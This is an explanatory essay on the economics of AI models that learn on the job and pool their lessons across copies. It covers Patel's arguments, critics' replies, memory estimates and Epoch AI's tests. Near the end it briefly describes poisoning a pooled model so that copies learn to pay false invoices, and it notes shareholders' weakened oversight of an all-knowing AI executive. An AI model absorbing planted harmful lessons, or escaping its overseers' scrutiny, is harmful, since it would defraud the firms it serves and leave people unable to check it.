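# The economics of AI systems that copy and merge what they learn on the job

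## What it means for AI systems to copy and merge experience

A company that has trained an AI model can run as many identical copies of it as it has chips for. Several writers, most prominently the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expect these copies to eventually learn from their jobs and share what they learn, so that every copy has the experience of all of them. Billions of copies could then gather more experience than any person or firm ever has, and some people expect economic growth to speed up sharply as a result. Nobody has built such a system, though parts of one exist.

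Suppose a thousand firms each use a copy of the same AI accountant. At one firm, a supplier sends a $9,000 invoice for a $10,000 order. The supplier has deducted $1,000 for goods the firm returned in the spring, but the invoice doesn't mention this. The AI accountant flags the invoice as an error. A human bookkeeper explains that the invoice is correct and tells the AI to record the full $10,000, then a separate $1,000 credit for the return. The AI makes both entries, and the books are right.

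The explanation's value depends on what the system does with it. If the explanation disappears when the session ends, it helps with only one invoice. The bookkeeper will have to explain again next time, and so will bookkeepers at the other 999 firms when a supplier does the same to them. If the system keeps the lesson for that one firm, it saves the bookkeeper time, but the other firms don't benefit. The company that sells the AI accountant also gains, because a customer who switches to a rival product has to start teaching again. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel compares such a switch to firing an employee who has months of context and training a new one from scratch.

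If the lesson goes to every copy, 999 other firms get it free, including the first firm's competitors. In return, the first firm receives whatever the other bookkeepers have taught. If each copy picks up one lesson a week, a firm that learns alone has 52 lessons after a year, and a firm in the pool has up to 52,000. The true number would be lower, since many lessons will be duplicates and some will hold at only one firm. For example, "Pay this supplier without a purchase order" may be a sensible rule where the two firms have a standing contract but invite fraud anywhere else.

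### Where a lesson can be stored

A model like this consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. In training, the developer's computers repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's output. Inference is the use of the finished model on new input, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each running copy working on its own task is called an instance. The thousand accountants all have the same weights and behave differently only because they receive different input.

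That material sits in the context window, the text and other input a model can take into account at once. The bookkeeper's explanation goes only there. Developers freeze the weights when they release a model, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, in the online publication Transformer, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. Freezing the weights makes sense because new training tends to overwrite old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback.

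A language model stores the few documents in its context window in great detail, but its weights retain very little about each of the many documents it was trained on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel works out the difference for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each token (a word or a piece of one) in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes of memory. The weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less than in the context window.

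One explanation in the context window is enough for the accountant to get the next such invoice right, for as long as the text stays there. But memory use grows with every item, and Patel thinks this approach can't scale to the sessions of more and more users. The weights don't grow as the model learns, so in principle they could absorb a thousand firms' experience, but one explanation barely changes them in any useful way. Models in training have very poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need a great deal of experience to become competent. Patel puts their sample efficiency at a millionth of a human's, without showing how he gets the figure.

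### Copying, learning and pooling

Discussions of AI systems that share what they learn tend to treat three abilities as one: copying a trained model, learning after release, and pooling what the copies learn.

Developers routinely copy a model so that it can serve millions of people at once. This already has unusual economic consequences, because the developer can spread the cost of training over every copy. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay, Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as its best human engineers, including their tacit knowledge. But copying only spreads what the model could do when its developer released it. The thousand accountants would start with the same abilities, but copying would not give the others what one of them later learned from the invoice.

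After release, models adapt well within a session but depend on saved notes between sessions, and people disagree about how much models can learn this way. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched the instrument, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that this would fail however good the notes were. He also says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would summarise a long session to save space and then undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

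The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing the instrument is a physical skill. The rule about the deducted credit, by contrast, fits in two sentences, and an accountant that reads them will probably apply it correctly. Much office work can be explained in the same way, but much of it can't, such as knowing which of a supplier's excuses to believe. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, but *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published on 24 November, still holds that missing learning abilities make models less productive at work.

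Pooling also exists in part, and the clearest cases come from Cursor, a tool for writing software. Its Tab model proposes a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. The company feeds those choices, from over 400 million requests a day, back into one shared model, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took the company one and a half to two hours, while most developers released a new model every few months. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

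The company later applied the method to Composer, a model for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new versions came as often as every five hours. The gains in their test were modest. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The learning here happened in a central training run, using records left by individual instances of Tab and Composer that served users with fixed weights. It was also narrow. Tab learned from hundreds of millions of records of the same kind, each showing whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. Patel wrote in his June 2026 essay that nobody had yet shown a model learning different things from different users in this way, because a single session yields too little data.

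Saved notes can hold a lot about one firm but usually stay with that firm, while Cursor's method reaches every user but extracts only one kind of lesson. The thousand accountants would need both the detail of the notes and the breadth of Cursor's method. One route is to give each firm its own updated weights and then combine them all into one model. Patel says in the August essay that the combining may be harder than the updating, but predicts, without giving an argument, that someone will solve it in due time.

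### Why experience is expensive to pass on

Two ideas from economics explain why people think this would matter so much. In 1990 Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the fact that knowledge is non-rival, meaning any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A thousand firms can use the same rule for booking credits at the same time, which they couldn't do with a truck. To double a factory's output, you need a second building and a second crew, but you can reuse the blueprints. So an economy that doubles its machines, workers and knowledge will more than double its output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

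Romer distinguished nonrival knowledge, which many people can use at once, from skill. A person's skill is rival, like a truck, because the person can work in only one place at a time. An AI accountant's skill is a set of numbers that can be copied and used at every desk at once. The chips that run it are still rival, and they may turn out to be the scarce resource.

Kenneth Arrow argued in his 1962 paper on learning by doing that producers get better as a by-product of producing. His best-known evidence came from aircraft factories, where the labour needed for the $N$th airframe of a given type was proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, so each doubling of cumulative output cut the labour per airframe by about a fifth.

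As an illustration, suppose the accountants follow that curve. If all thousand pool their experience, each has a thousand times as much to draw on as it would alone, and since $1000^{-1/3} = 1/10$, the work per invoice falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. This assumes, generously, that experience with one firm's invoices is as useful at the other 999 firms as at that firm. That assumption is nearly true of airframes of a single type, but not of invoices.

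Human organisations face the same curve but can't pool experience nearly this well. Hinton (2023) explains why in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* What a brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of that brain, so nobody can copy its connections to another brain. The learner has to imitate the teacher until a different brain produces similar results, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". This can take years, sometimes decades. In the January 2025 essay, Patel connects this with the rising age of top achievers, who may need longer to learn what others already know, and with the way talented people gather in a few cities for slightly better conversation. Organisations also lose a bookkeeper's experience when she moves to another employer, and it goes out of use when she retires.

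### Where the scenario comes from

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told a conference in May 2023 that whenever one model learns something, all the others know it. Brown reported the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The abstract of a lecture Hinton gave later that year described a mechanism in which thousands of identical copies study different data, then average the changes to their weights. This is a sound account of training, but it is wrong for released models at work, because their weights don't change and there is nothing to average. Patel's essays are in effect about extending Hinton's mechanism from training to models at work.

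Patel's January 2025 essay, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is about a single firm. In its scenario, a central AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learned through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. Patel gave himself a 25% chance of being roughly right. The essay assumes AI that can already do basically anything a human can, so it barely covers how such systems would come to learn on the job.

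By June 2025, Patel's main concern had become models' inability to learn on the job, which he argued was what kept them from replacing employees. He also extended his argument from one firm to the whole economy. Copies working in every occupation would combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job. He called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He saw no obvious way to build on-the-job learning into current models, but he thought that once someone did, the explosion could happen even if models weren't rapidly building smarter successors.

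Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, raised the number of copies to billions of human-like minds that can "copy and merge all their learnings". He also relayed a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on all of it in batches. Patel himself raised the first serious doubt about the value of so many copies. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he wondered whether the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

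### What divides opinion

Some critics doubt that any of this is necessary. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On that view, the accountant needs a well-organised file on its firm and a model good enough to use it, but the model's weights don't need to change.

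Others accept that learning on the job matters but think Patel had the order of events wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in a reply to the June 2025 essay that once AI systems speed up AI research, they will soon find a way to learn on the job too. Patel has since moved a long way towards this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field soon after.

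The remaining disagreements are mostly about amounts. It is unclear how much knowledge is retained when a developer combines lessons from thousands of different workplaces, and how soon the lessons start to repeat. Even a fully experienced AI accountant might add little to total output if production is limited by something else, such as chips, energy or a manager's approval. If output does rise, the gain could go to the developer that owns the pooled model, to the firms whose staff taught it, or to their customers.

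## The case that pooled experience would transform the economy

Patel argues in his June 2025 essay that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and that their raw intelligence matters less. His video editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, without anyone designing exercises for each part of their job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools around language models for related work, such as choosing clips and tidying transcripts, and he rated the models five out of ten. They often started above the level of an average person, but they didn't improve from month to month as the editors did.

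In a December 2025 essay, Patel argues that no fixed set of skills trained in beforehand can automate even one whole job, because the small tasks within a job differ from person to person and from day to day. His example comes from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply misses the point. The model would have to learn how this one lab prepares its slides, and the lab would then need another round of training for its next small task. He thinks this would be more trouble than it was worth, since a human assistant only needs someone to point out a few mistakes.

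Suppose the thousand AI accountants could learn as the assistant does and pool what they learned. Running around the clock at human speed, they would log 8.76 million hours a year, about as many as 110 bookkeepers work in 40-year careers. They could also learn from copies of the same model in other occupations. Those copies might work in the billing office of every supplier, which no human bookkeeper has done. If one of them learned why a supplier deducts credits from invoices without mentioning them, the AI accountants would understand the $9,000 invoice without anyone explaining it.

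Patel's boldest claim is that such a model might quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without further improvements to its learning algorithm, the procedure that turns experience into ability. A surgeon's brain learns in much the same way at 45 as at 30, but the surgeon is far better after 15 years of operations. The pooled model would likewise improve by working more jobs and retaining the experience from all of them.

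Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a rough calculation that supports this in a reply to the June 2025 essay. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and expected developers to soon use $10^{27}$ on a single training run, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, using the same amount of computation, Greenblatt thought it would almost immediately become vastly superhuman. But he added that learning this efficiently may take far more computation per experience than a brain uses, in which case the model would improve more slowly.

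Employers also have to adopt these systems before the economy can change. Patel expects them to do so quickly. He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison to skilled and enterprising immigrants, who find useful work soon after they arrive, and reasons that AI systems with the same abilities should too. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that broad deployment could well bring very rapid growth for some time. He wouldn't say how rapid, noting that the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

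### Specialists that report to a central model

The June 2025 essay describes one AI that learns every job but leaves open whether every copy must carry all that knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, has proposed a hive mind in which the copies could specialise. According to Patel's December 2025 essay, each agent would have a "cognitive core", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for a basic ability to reason, plus the knowledge and skills for its own job. The developer would move the agents' lessons into the central model by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's behaviour.

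Each accountant, for example, could work at its firm for a month and adapt to it. The developer would then train the central model on the experience of all thousand and make the next month's accountants from the improved model. A plumbing adviser made from that model wouldn't need what they had learned about bookkeeping. Patel argued in the January 2025 essay that such specialists would probably differ more in skill than in factual knowledge, because facts take up very little room in a model. Even Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, contained more information about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows.

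Developers already do something like the distillation step before release. According to a summary by sergiopaniego (2026) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one use of distillation in frontier models is to merge several experts into a single model. The developer makes each expert by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and then trains one model to do what all of them can. But these experts are trained on tasks that the developer has chosen and can score. Millidge's agents would learn unplanned lessons on real jobs, and some of those lessons would be wrong. His suggestion doesn't explain how the central model would choose between two AI accountants that had learned opposite rules.

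### Inside an automated firm

The January 2025 essay applies the same ideas to a company staffed entirely by AI, which could copy whole teams as well as individuals. A human firm can't put a small group that works unusually well together, such as the early employees of SpaceX, on many projects at once, and it loses the group when the members leave. An AI firm could put a thousand copies of such a team on a thousand projects and keep the mix of skills that made it successful.

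New workers would need almost no training. In the December 2025 essay, Patel imagines a new AI worker that reads all of a company's messages and files in minutes and takes on the skills its AI colleagues have already learned. Hiring would also be less risky. Patel compares hiring to what economists call a market for lemons (slang for bad used cars), because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire does a lot of damage. A firm that already has a good AI accountant could start another copy and know its quality in advance.

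Management would change the most. A chief executive today learns about the company through reports and dashboards that leave out most of what employees see. In the January essay, the central AI version of Sundar Pichai learns from every customer conversation and engineering decision that its copies take part in. Those copies replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, so a single AI in effect reviews every code change and handles every negotiation. Patel thinks it would be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central model, because one good strategic decision can be worth billions. Before a takeover bid for eBay, for instance, the model could simulate the next three years of the market and how regulators would respond.

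Patel also expects the principal-agent problem to disappear inside the firm but get worse between shareholders and executives. The problem is that employees don't always do what their employer wants, either because they have aims of their own or because they lack judgement. Patel claims that copies of one AI would have neither fault. But an AI executive would know everything about the company, while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

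A firm could have several of these advantages without pooling anything. It could copy a good team, or start another copy of an accountant it trusts, even if the model never learned anything after release. Pooling adds the well-informed central model and the new worker that starts with its colleagues' experience. But it also weakens the promise of hiring without uncertainty. If the developer updates the weights every day, the accountant a firm tested in March will not be quite the same in April. The firm would have to keep testing it, much as Patel thinks governments will have to repeat their safety checks every month or quarter once models keep changing, as he writes in an August 2026 essay.

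### Why firms might grow, and what could stop them

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist, since people could buy each other's work on the market. He answered that using the market has costs. A firm that employs a bookkeeper doesn't have to find one, agree a price and write a contract every time an invoice arrives. Managing people also has costs, and a firm stops growing when doing one more thing itself would cost as much as buying it. In the January 2025 essay, Patel argues that AI would make coordinating work inside a firm so cheap that firms would probably become much larger. Exact copies of one model could exchange their internal numerical states directly, without losing information as people do in memos and meetings.

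This argument for large firms holds only if AI lowers the costs of management by more than it lowers the costs of using the market. AI could also make buying easier for a small firm by comparing a hundred suppliers, negotiating with the best ones and checking their work. The better reason to expect large firms is that companies guard their trade secrets and their customers' data. An accountant and a supplier's billing agent could pool everything if one company owned both, but two separate companies would probably refuse. This reason is weaker if the developer pools lessons from all its customers, as in Patel's June 2025 version, because a small firm then gets much of the benefit without merging with anyone.

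Copying might also let successful firms reproduce, which human firms can hardly do. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, asks why the best-run companies don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Evolution needs things that differ from each other, selection among them, and offspring that resemble their parents. Companies differ widely in efficiency, and bankruptcy removes some of them, but a division that a company spins off may be nothing like its parent. Gwern attributes this to companies being made up of people. The older essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* attributes it more specifically to senior officers, who give a company much of its character and can't be duplicated. Patel replies that AI firms can copy the whole company, including the chief executive.

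If a successful firm could both grow and reproduce so easily, one firm might take over the whole economy. Gwern gives a reason why it might not. Planners inside a company work towards stand-ins for success, such as sales targets or satisfaction scores, and fast, clever planning towards the wrong target can do a lot of damage. The threat of bankruptcy provides much less detailed feedback, since a company's survival or failure is a single result of billions of decisions. But that result reflects actual success, so it exposes errors that the internal scores miss. Patel accepts this, and expects AI firms to be much larger than today's, with profit and loss in the market still determining which of them last.

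Sutskever expects many firms for a different reason. He told Patel that one company might spend heavily on becoming excellent at litigation, for example, and that others would then see little point in learning it all again. Patel objected that the first company to get such a learner could put an instance into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things wouldn't go that way. Neither offered evidence, and there can't be much until someone builds such a learner.

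### What the argument takes for granted

Patel's 25% confidence in the January 2025 essay is conditional on human-level AIs existing, so the chance of seeing such firms by any particular date is lower. Ege Erdil, who helped develop the essay, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

Patel's argument rests partly on the ordinary observations that developers copy models all the time and people get better at their jobs with practice. His claim that practice is the main reason people are valuable is less certain. His support for it comes largely from his own editors and from conversations like the one about the slides. In the December 2025 essay, he also writes that some people add almost nothing to office work while top AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Experience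 may explain part of that gap, but talent probably explains a lot of it. If so, the abilities a model has on release matter more than Patel's argument suggests.

It is an assumption that AI will get from there to learning any job as a person does. In November 2026, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but still couldn't be his video editor. Millidge is more optimistic, but he doesn't consider the matter settled. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge had to name the most likely technical reason that AI would not have transformed the world by 2036. His answer, which he thought unlikely to happen, was that models would stay excellent at whatever developers turned into an exercise without carrying that skill over to the real world, and that continual learning would remain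 unsolved.

Pooling has only narrow precedents, such as Cursor's training on accepted edits and the merging of expert models before release. The claim that lessons from one occupation help in another is even weaker. It seems plausible for an accountant and a billing office, but much less so for an accountant and a plumber. Customers would also have to agree to pooling, and the supplier in the example might not want its billing habits explained to every firm it sells to.

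These assumptions don't all have to hold for the scenario to matter. If lessons didn't carry over between occupations, a thousand AI accountants could still make each other better at accounting. A large bank could still pool what the copies in its own branches learned, even if companies refused to share with each other. But in either case there would be no single model that improves at everything at once, and so no reason to expect an explosion without better algorithms.

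### Whether copies would think too much alike

In the same November 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutskever what could be gained from having many copies of him. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". Patel had noticed that even models from different companies are very alike. Sutskever attributed this to pre-training, the long first stage of training, in which all developers use much the same data. Patel added that making a model's output more random to get more variety produces gibberish.

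This objection hardly matters for routine work, where a firm wants all thousand accountants to book the credit in the same way. It is a stronger objection to the January 2025 essay's claim about invention. Patel relies on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that societies are more inventive when ideas pass freely among many engaged minds. Patel infers that millions of AI copies with perfect communication would be more inventive still. But Henrich's evidence comes from people, who differ in upbringing, training and temperament, and so have something to tell each other. A million identical copies with the same information could all come up with the same idea.

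Patel's August 2026 essay contains a reply, although he doesn't present it as one. He counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all similar because they learned from roughly the same data. He predicts that AIs will diverge once they learn from experience, because their experiences will differ. This is plausible, within limits. After five years, a copy in a hospital's billing department and a copy at a construction company should notice different things about the same set of accounts.

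But pooling would undo much of this. The more completely the developer merges what the copies learn, the more alike they become, until they all have the same experience and Sutskever's objection applies again. Patel's prediction is therefore most convincing for AIs from rival developers with different customers, and least convincing for copies in a single pool. Pooling also weakens the idea of firms that evolve. A firm whose copies shared everything could reproduce perfectly, which human firms can't do, but its offspring would all be the same, so the market couldn't select among them as it does among human firms.

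A developer could keep more variety by pooling less often. Millidge's specialists would stay different between batches, and a firm could let two departments work in their own ways for a year before merging anything. Sutskever suggested that competition could also help, since an agent that sees others trying one approach to a problem has a reason to try another. He offered this as a possibility, without experimental evidence.

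Having every copy learn the same lessons also creates a security risk. In the August 2026 essay, Patel asks how a developer that combines lessons from many users could stop a user from planting something harmful in the shared model. A fraudster who persuades one of a thousand AI accountants to pay false invoices can rob one firm if the accountants learn separately, but if they pool what they learn, the other 999 may start paying false invoices as well.

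## The case that models can do without learning from each job

A developer could keep bad lessons from spreading between firms by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Each firm's lessons would stay in a file at that firm, so a fraudster who fooled one AI accountant would corrupt only that file. Several people think little would be lost, because a good model given the right file can do most jobs without updating its weights.

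### Better files instead of new weights

Lambert argued in 2025, in a reply to Patel on Interconnects, that models can do without learning from each job. He objects to the goal of making AI learn as people do, and compares the industry to aircraft builders who already have the Wright brothers' aeroplane and now want a 737, not a bird. He expects systems of several models, with long context windows and good search through a user's past work, to become indistinguishable from a system that learns continually.

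On this account, Patel's tools disappointed him because they had so little information to work with. Lambert knew of nobody who had gathered everything relevant to their job in a form a model could easily read. He hadn't done it himself, although all the writing on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens by GPT-5 Pro's estimate, and some context windows could already hold that much. He expected the tools for managing such material to improve in 2026, and thought that in 2027 models might use it well enough to seem to adapt quickly.

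Some of this has happened. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out, according to *GPT-6 Astra*. A feature like this might have saved the improvement that Claude Code undid while working with Patel. But Lambert concedes that this kind of learning may not lead to what AI leaders call superintelligence. If he is right, AI accountants could become very good at their jobs without any single model learning every job.

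Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went further in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). Patel had said that if all progress stopped, the models of the time would not change the economy more than the internet did. Mowshowitz thought that even models stuck at that level would be transformative, because businesses would reorganise work around what the models do well rather than wait for them to fit into jobs designed for people.

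He also thinks people give up on AI after investing very little in it. An American doctor needs a college degree, medical school and a residency, and many other employees spend years costing more than they bring in. Patel's hundred hours of building tools are little by comparison. A firm that took training its AI accountant as seriously might give it a few hundred past invoices with the bookkeeper's corrections, a program that matches credits to returned goods, and instructions to pass anything odd to a supervisor, all without changing the model's weights.

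Mowshowitz doesn't say how large the effect would be, and he notes that people disagree about what "transformative" means. He quotes a reply from Greenblatt that falls between the two positions. Greenblatt thought that something other than a lack of learning on the job, often plain confusion, held models back in most useful tasks, but he doubted that they would automate most office work without further progress.

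### Whether a context window could hold three years of work

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for long context windows in a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said that training and what a model picks up within its context window might together be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches a large population of top experts. He was more confident that the two would be enough to earn trillions of dollars. He said Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but that most of the value didn't depend on it.

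His best example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context window and starts work. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what earlier engineers decided. His objection is fair, although accounting also leaves good records. An AI accountant could read every invoice and email from the past three years, but it wouldn't find the bookkeeper's reasons for distrusting a supplier if she never wrote them down.

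Anthropic's sales are strong evidence that models can be worth a lot without learning from each customer. Amodei said the company's annual revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. That is still far from trillions of dollars, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that revenue will reach that level.

Patel asked how context windows could grow enough to hold six months of experience. He said they had grown from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, but much less since. He added that users reported models getting worse when the window was very full. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said the developer has to train the model on longer contexts and find enough memory to serve them, and that models may get worse in long sessions because they were trained on shorter ones.

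The memory is easy to estimate. If a worker reads and thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, three years come to

$$40{,}000 \times 365 \times 3 \approx 44 \text{ million tokens},$$

or about 44 times the million or so that leading models could take in by mid-2026. For every token, Llama 3 70B stores two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that makes the 320 kilobytes Patel gives, and so 44 million tokens need about 14 terabytes. The weights need only 0.14 terabytes, so the accountant's memories would take up a hundred times as much room as the accountant. They would fill the fast memory of an entire Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, and a thousand accountants would need a thousand racks.

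Llama 3 dates from 2024, and newer designs need less memory. DeepSeek V3, which a Chinese company released at the end of that year, stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. That is about 70 kilobytes per token, so three years takes about 3 terabytes, and storing each number in one byte would halve that. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel mentions other ways to save memory, such as compacting the stored numbers after the model has read the text, and he doesn't think the design of models is the main obstacle. Chips are improving too, and Nvidia plans a system for 2028 with about 147 terabytes, enough for nearly 50 accountants at 3 terabytes each.

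Keeping a complete record is therefore expensive but may soon be possible for valuable jobs. Most jobs don't need one. The rule about the deducted credit takes perhaps 40 tokens, so a thousand rules like it would take 40,000 tokens, or 13 gigabytes even on Llama 3. Most of what an accountant sees in three years is routine, and the firm could safely let the model forget it. But a short file only works if the model writes down the right things and can act on them later.

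### What notes leave out

In his August 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel returns to the saxophone students and argues that even an endless queue of them couldn't write good enough notes, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

Mowshowitz isn't sure that models need to learn from each job. A model can receive millions of tokens of instruction, and its teacher can restart it from the same state as often as necessary. It can also build tools. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The skill would then be stored in the program, so neither the notes nor the model's weights would have to hold it. A program can match credits to returned goods, but nobody knows how to write one that decides which supplier is lying.

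The research organisation Epoch AI has tested learning from notes more directly, using Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose this game because models probably hadn't memorised something so obscure. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), three leading models played the same opening segment up to 30 times. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted, so they were free to experiment in the earlier ones. The models didn't improve. They kept taking damage that a good player would avoid, and they tried few of the available decks of cards.

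Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. This test resembles Patel's music lesson, with an expert writing the notes, and the result is about what he would expect. But a later guide with specific steps to follow helped more, so the small gain was partly due to how the first guide was written.

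Newer models also write better notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its score without practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two to three more. The best models' average scores were also above the median human player's by then. An outside audit had found contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in the models' notes, and Epoch agrees that a better setup might show more learning.

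These results weaken the claim that models can't learn a complicated skill from their own notes. They are weaker evidence about how much models could learn from six months on a job. Giving models 18 games instead of 10 made so little difference that Epoch stopped giving them the extra games in September, whereas people can need dozens of games to master the one tested. Within a single session, models can learn very fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than people did to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

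Patel also replies that a complete record would be the wrong thing to keep. In the June essay, he notes that some people can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with metaphors and abstractions. Most people forget the details and keep a general understanding, which they can apply to new cases. He concludes that models should compress their experience into their weights, as people compress theirs into the brain.

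The board game offers some support for compression. In August, Epoch compared two ways of handling long sessions, one that summarised the history after 250,000 tokens and another that did so only when the context window was nearly full. Four of five models scored better with the earlier summaries, by between 0.4 and 13.3 percentage points, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. Most of these models therefore did better with less detail, but the summaries were ordinary text, and the weights never changed. Patel's evidence that the weights are the right place to store what a model learns is an analogy with the brain, and Fable 5's result suggests that some models can make good use of the detail.

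### Learning between one model and the next

Human knowledge has grown for thousands of years, even though the people who hold it die, because each generation teaches the next, which then starts from a better position. AI developers could do the same with successive models by training each new model on the best work of the one released a few months earlier. This resembles Millidge's hive mind, except that no instance needs to change its weights on the job.

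Frequent retraining could gradually become continual learning. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Kokotajlo says that *AI 2027* depicts developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. A firm would then care little whether anyone called the model frozen. Under this argument, developers should still train the model's weights on data from jobs, but they don't need a separate update for each job. Anything specific to one firm would still have to be stored in that firm's file.

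A model can't get better just by studying its own output, however. Let $p$ be the probabilities that a model assigns to possible texts, and $q$ the probabilities it assigns after more training. Its average error on text it wrote itself is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)$ is fixed and $D$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The error is lowest when $q = p$, which means that with enough samples, the best thing for the model to do is stay as it is. If the developer samples only the likeliest texts, repeated training makes the model more and more certain of what it already believed.

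New knowledge has to come from outside the model, such as the bookkeeper's explanation or a payment that bounces. The developer would want to train on finished work that somebody had checked, and leave out the rough reasoning behind it. If nobody checks the work, one model's mistakes can pass into the next model, which will repeat them more confidently. Accounts are fairly easy to check because the books have to balance. But Patel points out in the June essay that a business plan or a court case may take years to succeed or fail, and that nobody can rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

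### Tests on real work

Frozen models have become much more useful without learning from each job. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, with human judges comparing their work to a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's in 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and in 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer agents combined better models with better surrounding software, but their work still fell short in more than four in five projects.

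Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and only 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. The leading private models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where models with freely downloadable weights still struggled. All the models fell short on open-ended tasks that needed judgement, such as designing an informative experiment.

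In November, Hong tested six recent models on real tasks from Epoch for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

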